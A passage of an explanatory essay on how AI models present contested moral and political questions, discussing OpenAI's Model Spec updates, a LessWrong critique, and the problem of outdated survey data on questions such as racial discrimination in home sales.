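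One objection is that showing both sides can hide a difference in evidence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the approach crude and recommends distinguishing clearly between facts and values. That distinction helps with factual questions, such as whether vaccines work, but doesn't settle which moral views a model should present. As fewer people support letting homeowners refuse a buyer because of race, a model has to stop presenting the question as an ordinary two-sided debate at some point, but no percentage of support determines when. Because the range of views changes, a model with outdated survey results may present a settled question as open or miss a new disagreement.

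OpenAI's rules combine several of these positions. In February 2025, OpenAI encouraged its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully "without promoting any particular agenda". In October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the updated spec has firm safety boundaries and new defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. Supporting agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

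In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to contested questions has probably changed little. The age of a model's data matters in practice because a model that has learned the norms of 2015 could follow the default on social norms faithfully and still behave in an outdated way.

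Of the four positions, anticipating later opinion has the weakest case. The other three suit different requests, even on the same subject. If someone asks how many Americans would let a homeowner refuse a buyer because of race, the model should give the latest survey result. If someone asks why people have disagreed about such laws, it should explain each side in terms that side would accept. If a seller asks for help choosing between two equal offers, the model should not favour either buyer because of race, whatever the next survey finds.
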